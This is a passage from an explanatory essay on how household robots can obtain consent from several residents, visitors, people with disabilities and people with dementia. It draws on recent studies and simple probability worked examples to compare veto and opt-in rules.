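A more recent system infers ownership by watching people use things. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, tested it with 30 questions about objects in three hours of sitcom footage, and it answered 84% correctly. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they simulated frequent mix-ups between people. An error rate of one in six may be tolerable for the system's intended use, such as finding somebody's backpack, but not for throwing things away. The system can also label an object "shared" or "unknown", and a robot with a bin should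 leave such objects alone until it has asked. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed and moved objects are difficult and that long-term observation raises privacy concerns. A guest like Ruth may not have agreed to be observed at all.

Letting anyone veto can make the robot look much better supervised without giving the person affected any more control. In the earlier worked example, a person had a 43.2% chance of a real opportunity to refuse a proposal. If three people are at home and their chances are independent, at least one of them has that opportunity about 82% of the time ($1 - 0.568^3$), but Maya's own chance of refusing a job that involves her papers is still 43.2%. Ruth may also keep quiet because she considers the papers not her concern, just as some passers-by left the campus robot alone because it was somebody else's property. And if each of the three people objects to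 one welcome job in ten, 27% of welcome jobs will be blocked.

A combination of rules would work better than any single one. The robot should throw away Maya's papers only with her permission. Tom's account could limit what the robot does, but not give it permission to handle other people's belongings. Anyone present could pause the robot until Maya decides. Tan and colleagues give the example of a bystander who stops a robot from taking a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", from which the robot learns to stop and whom to ask. The robot would need Ruth's own permission for actions that affect her, such as moving her bag.

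Current AI models might not follow such a rule reliably. In Kim and colleagues' simulated households, every leading model tested had its lowest success rate in the episodes about managing several people, especially when residents made competing requests. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, asking them to choose the robot's next action from a list. In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area for donation or disposal when the owner stops to look through some mementos. The models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preference, they chose a wrong action about 80% of the time. Choosing from a list is not the same as controlling a robot, but a household shouldn't rely on a written instruction such as "always put the owner's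 wishes first". Separate software could check for the owner's permission before the robot's arm moves.

### Research that assumes one person at a time

*The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 studies of robots that take the initiative around groups. In 38 of them (60%), the robot treated each person as a separate target and relied on signals such as their gaze and distance. Twenty of the 38 did not mention this as a limitation. In 29 studies, including four of the 38, the robot also used some information about the group itself, such as how long each member had spoken.

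Robots showed nearly all of this group-aware behaviour after they had joined the interaction. The review includes 24 or 25 studies in which a robot had to approach or join an existing group, and in 22 of them the robot treated the members as individuals. The kitchen robot is in a similar position when it enters and makes a proposal to people who are already talking.

The assumption of a single addressee is probably more common in the field as a whole than in the review, which includes only studies with groups. Tanjim and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 28% of 587 papers on human-robot interaction covered more than interactions between one person and one robot.

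They also describe three ways robots fail with groups of people. In 18 studies, people the robot was not addressing felt excluded or could not take part properly. In nine, the robot addressed one person before the group had decided whether to respond. In six, it misread signals between members, for example by mistaking a glance at a companion for a loss of interest.

All three failures could affect consent. If Maya were at the table with Ruth when the light pulsed, they might look at each other, and Ruth might ask, "Are those yours?" A robot that interpreted the look as indifference, or allowed only a few seconds for objections, would take the papers before Maya and Ruth had worked out whose they were. The veto window should therefore be longer when several people are present.

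Most of the reviewed studies took place in laboratories, and the review mainly covers public places. It also excludes robots that only change the surroundings, for example by adjusting room settings. A robot that quietly clears a table is more like those robots than one that starts a conversation, so the review provides little direct evidence of how families would respond to it.

### Who can perceive and answer a proposal

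Identifying the right person is of little use if that person can't perceive the signal or reply to it.

- **Low vision.** A light, a turn of the head and a path projected on the floor may all go unnoticed. Mistakes may also do more harm, because someone who finds a mug by remembering its place can lose it when the robot moves it a metre.
- **Hearing loss.** Tones and speech may fail, and so may the warning that other people get from the noise of the robot's motors. On a video call, the person may be reading captions or the caller's lips, so even a light competes with the conversation.
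- **Limited movement.** The person may understand the proposal perfectly but be unable to raise a hand or reach a button before the veto window closes.
- **Children.** A child may be the first to notice the light and think it is a game, or may stop the robot for fun. Robots do address children, as the one in the family-reminder trial did during homework, but tests of signals often involve only adults. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) had participants aged 20 to 76 online and 19 to 69 in a museum.

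In the worked example, a person has a 43.2% chance of a real opportunity to refuse. If low vision reduces the chance of noticing the light from 0.6 to 0.1, that figure falls to 7.2%. If limited movement instead reduces the chance of answering in time from 0.9 to 0.3, it falls to about 14%, and making the light impossible to miss would raise it only to 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the remedy depends on which step fails. A person with low vision needs a different signal, while a person with limited movement needs more time or an easier way to reply.

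Older people in one small study often wanted to be asked for explicit confirmation before a motorised drawer closed or a robotic cart moved, mainly to avoid surprise and injury. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people in their 70s and 80s about everyday difficulties such as finding things, taking medicine and carrying objects. In a second round, the same four watched videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the home. They also wanted to know what the furniture would do and why. One asked for adjustable drawer speeds so as not to be startled, and another asked for spoken notice of where the cart would go.

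Even so, all four participants wanted the cart to come automatically when their hands were full. They could not easily press a button or gesture then, so standing permission would suit this job well. Lee and colleagues recommend combining voice, lights and previews of movement, with alternatives such as app buttons in case speech or cameras fail. The study had four participants, who only watched videos, so it is better evidence of what designers should test than of what older people in general want.

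For people with motor impairments, even a small confirming gesture can take real effort. Nguyen and Mayer (2026), in *When Noticing Is Not a Command*, propose a cleaning robot that reads replies from electrical activity in the brain, recorded by a headset. The first stage estimates the probability $p_r$ that the user has noticed something that needs cleaning. If this exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the robot gives a subtle cue, such as a soft chime or a change of light. The second stage estimates the probability $p_c$ that the user endorses the proposal, and the robot cleans only if

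$$p_r > \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad p_c > \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a second threshold. Hesitation and a lack of confirmation both count as a veto, so this is an opt-in rule with a very low-effort answer.

The paper has no participants or findings yet. It outlines a study in which participants would wear the headset while a hidden operator controlled the robot, then report whether they had wanted it to act. Nguyen and Mayer acknowledge that brain signals for noticing and endorsing may overlap and vary between people. Even a perfect reading might show only that the user liked the idea, not that they gave permission.

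The opt-in rule is harder on users who can't do the robot's tasks themselves. Someone who can't mop up a spill may have to live with a slippery floor if the headset misses their yes, and Nguyen and Mayer accept that their design may delay useful help. But someone who can't reach into a bin also loses more when the robot wrongly throws something away. A user could address both problems by giving standing permission for spills and requiring a clear yes before the robot discards anything.

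### Signals through several senses

Redundant channels can help because people who miss one signal may notice another. Suppose the person with low vision also wears a wristband that vibrates, and notices the vibration 60% of the time. If the two signals are independent, the chance of noticing at least one is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.4$, or 64%. The person's chance of a real opportunity to refuse then rises from about 7% to 46%.

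Spoken proposals may disturb other people in the home. If a robot speaks ten proposals a day in a household of four and each concerns only one person, the other three may each overhear all ten, for a total of up to 30 interruptions a day. Office workers minded a similar disturbance when a swaying partition meant for one colleague distracted the rest.

Speech can also reveal private information. If the robot asks Maya aloud whether to throw out the letter from the clinic, Ruth learns about the letter. Kim and colleagues test a similar kind of discretion in one episode, where a man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée. The robot fails if it discloses the secret, hints at it or lies when she asks.

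A wristband or phone can alert one person without disturbing everybody else, so a household could use private channels for ordinary proposals and keep loud, shared ones for danger. But visitors won't have a wristband, and residents will sometimes leave theirs on the charger. This is another reason to prefer the opt-in rule for anything hard to reverse. Under that rule, the robot can also use fewer channels, but it will leave more jobs undone.

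### People who cannot reliably consent

Adding more channels does not help someone who perceives a proposal but can't understand or remember it. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, interviewed 14 people who support those with dementia, including four family caregivers, three professional caregivers and two specialist nurses. The interviewees described disorientation as something that comes and goes during the day. Eleven said confusion about time was the most common form. One described people looking at a clock designed for dementia and immediately forgetting what it showed.

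Twelve of the 14 caregivers interviewed were generally open to help from a robot if it supported people instead of correcting them. Correction can cause distress, and caregivers sometimes deliberately let a mistake pass. Ten wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in some situations, such as when there was a safety risk or the robot was uncertain. Akinrintoyo and Salomons did not interview anyone with dementia or test a robot, and they note that caregivers' views may differ from those of the people they care for.

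Someone who forgets what a clock shows may also forget a proposal before the veto window closes. Silence is therefore especially weak evidence here. Let $q$ be the chance that a person can notice, understand and answer a proposal in time. Assume that people who agree stay silent and people who object say so whenever they can. Silence is then

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

times as likely from someone who agrees as from someone who objects. For an attentive adult with $q = 0.9$, the ratio is 10, so silence tells the robot a good deal. In the worked example, with $q = 0.432$, it is about 1.8. For a person who is badly disoriented, $q$ might be 0.05, which gives a ratio of 1.05. The robot then knows almost nothing more after the silence than it did before.

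A person with dementia can still give meaningful consent to some things. Because disorientation fluctuates, they may be able to decide about a mug in the morning but not about a pile of letters that evening. One participant thought the robot should know whether a person prefers to be told or asked. Where possible, the robot should choose a good time of day for the person, ask about one object they can see, and leave the decision open if the answer is unclear.

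When the person can't decide, a caregiver may have to decide for them. Caring for someone does not in itself give a caregiver legal authority over their affairs. That authority depends on local law and on arrangements such as a power of attorney. Ethically, a caregiver can reasonably authorise routine help that benefits the person and is easy to reverse, such as spoken reminders or clearing dishes. Throwing out letters or keepsakes needs much stronger grounds, because the person might object if they understood. A caregiver's authorisation also isn't the person's own consent. Several participants made clear that caregivers have an interest in reducing their workload, so making care easier is not enough to justify a task.

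A person's refusal should stop the robot even when a caregiver has approved the job. Valid consent has to be informed, but people can object to what is happening to them without fully understanding it. If someone says no, grips what the robot is holding or becomes upset, the robot should let go and tell the caregiver. It might have to continue if stopping would cause serious harm, such as when it is turning off the stove under a burning pan. But if someone with dementia heads for the front door at night, the robot should call a caregiver instead of blocking the way.

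The robot must also respect a refusal after the person has forgotten giving it. Suppose someone doesn't want to part with their letters but would say yes one time in five out of confusion. If the robot doesn't record refusals and asks five times, it has about a 67% chance of getting at least one yes ($1 - 0.8^5$). The robot should therefore record the first no and leave the letters alone until a caregiver has talked to the person about them.
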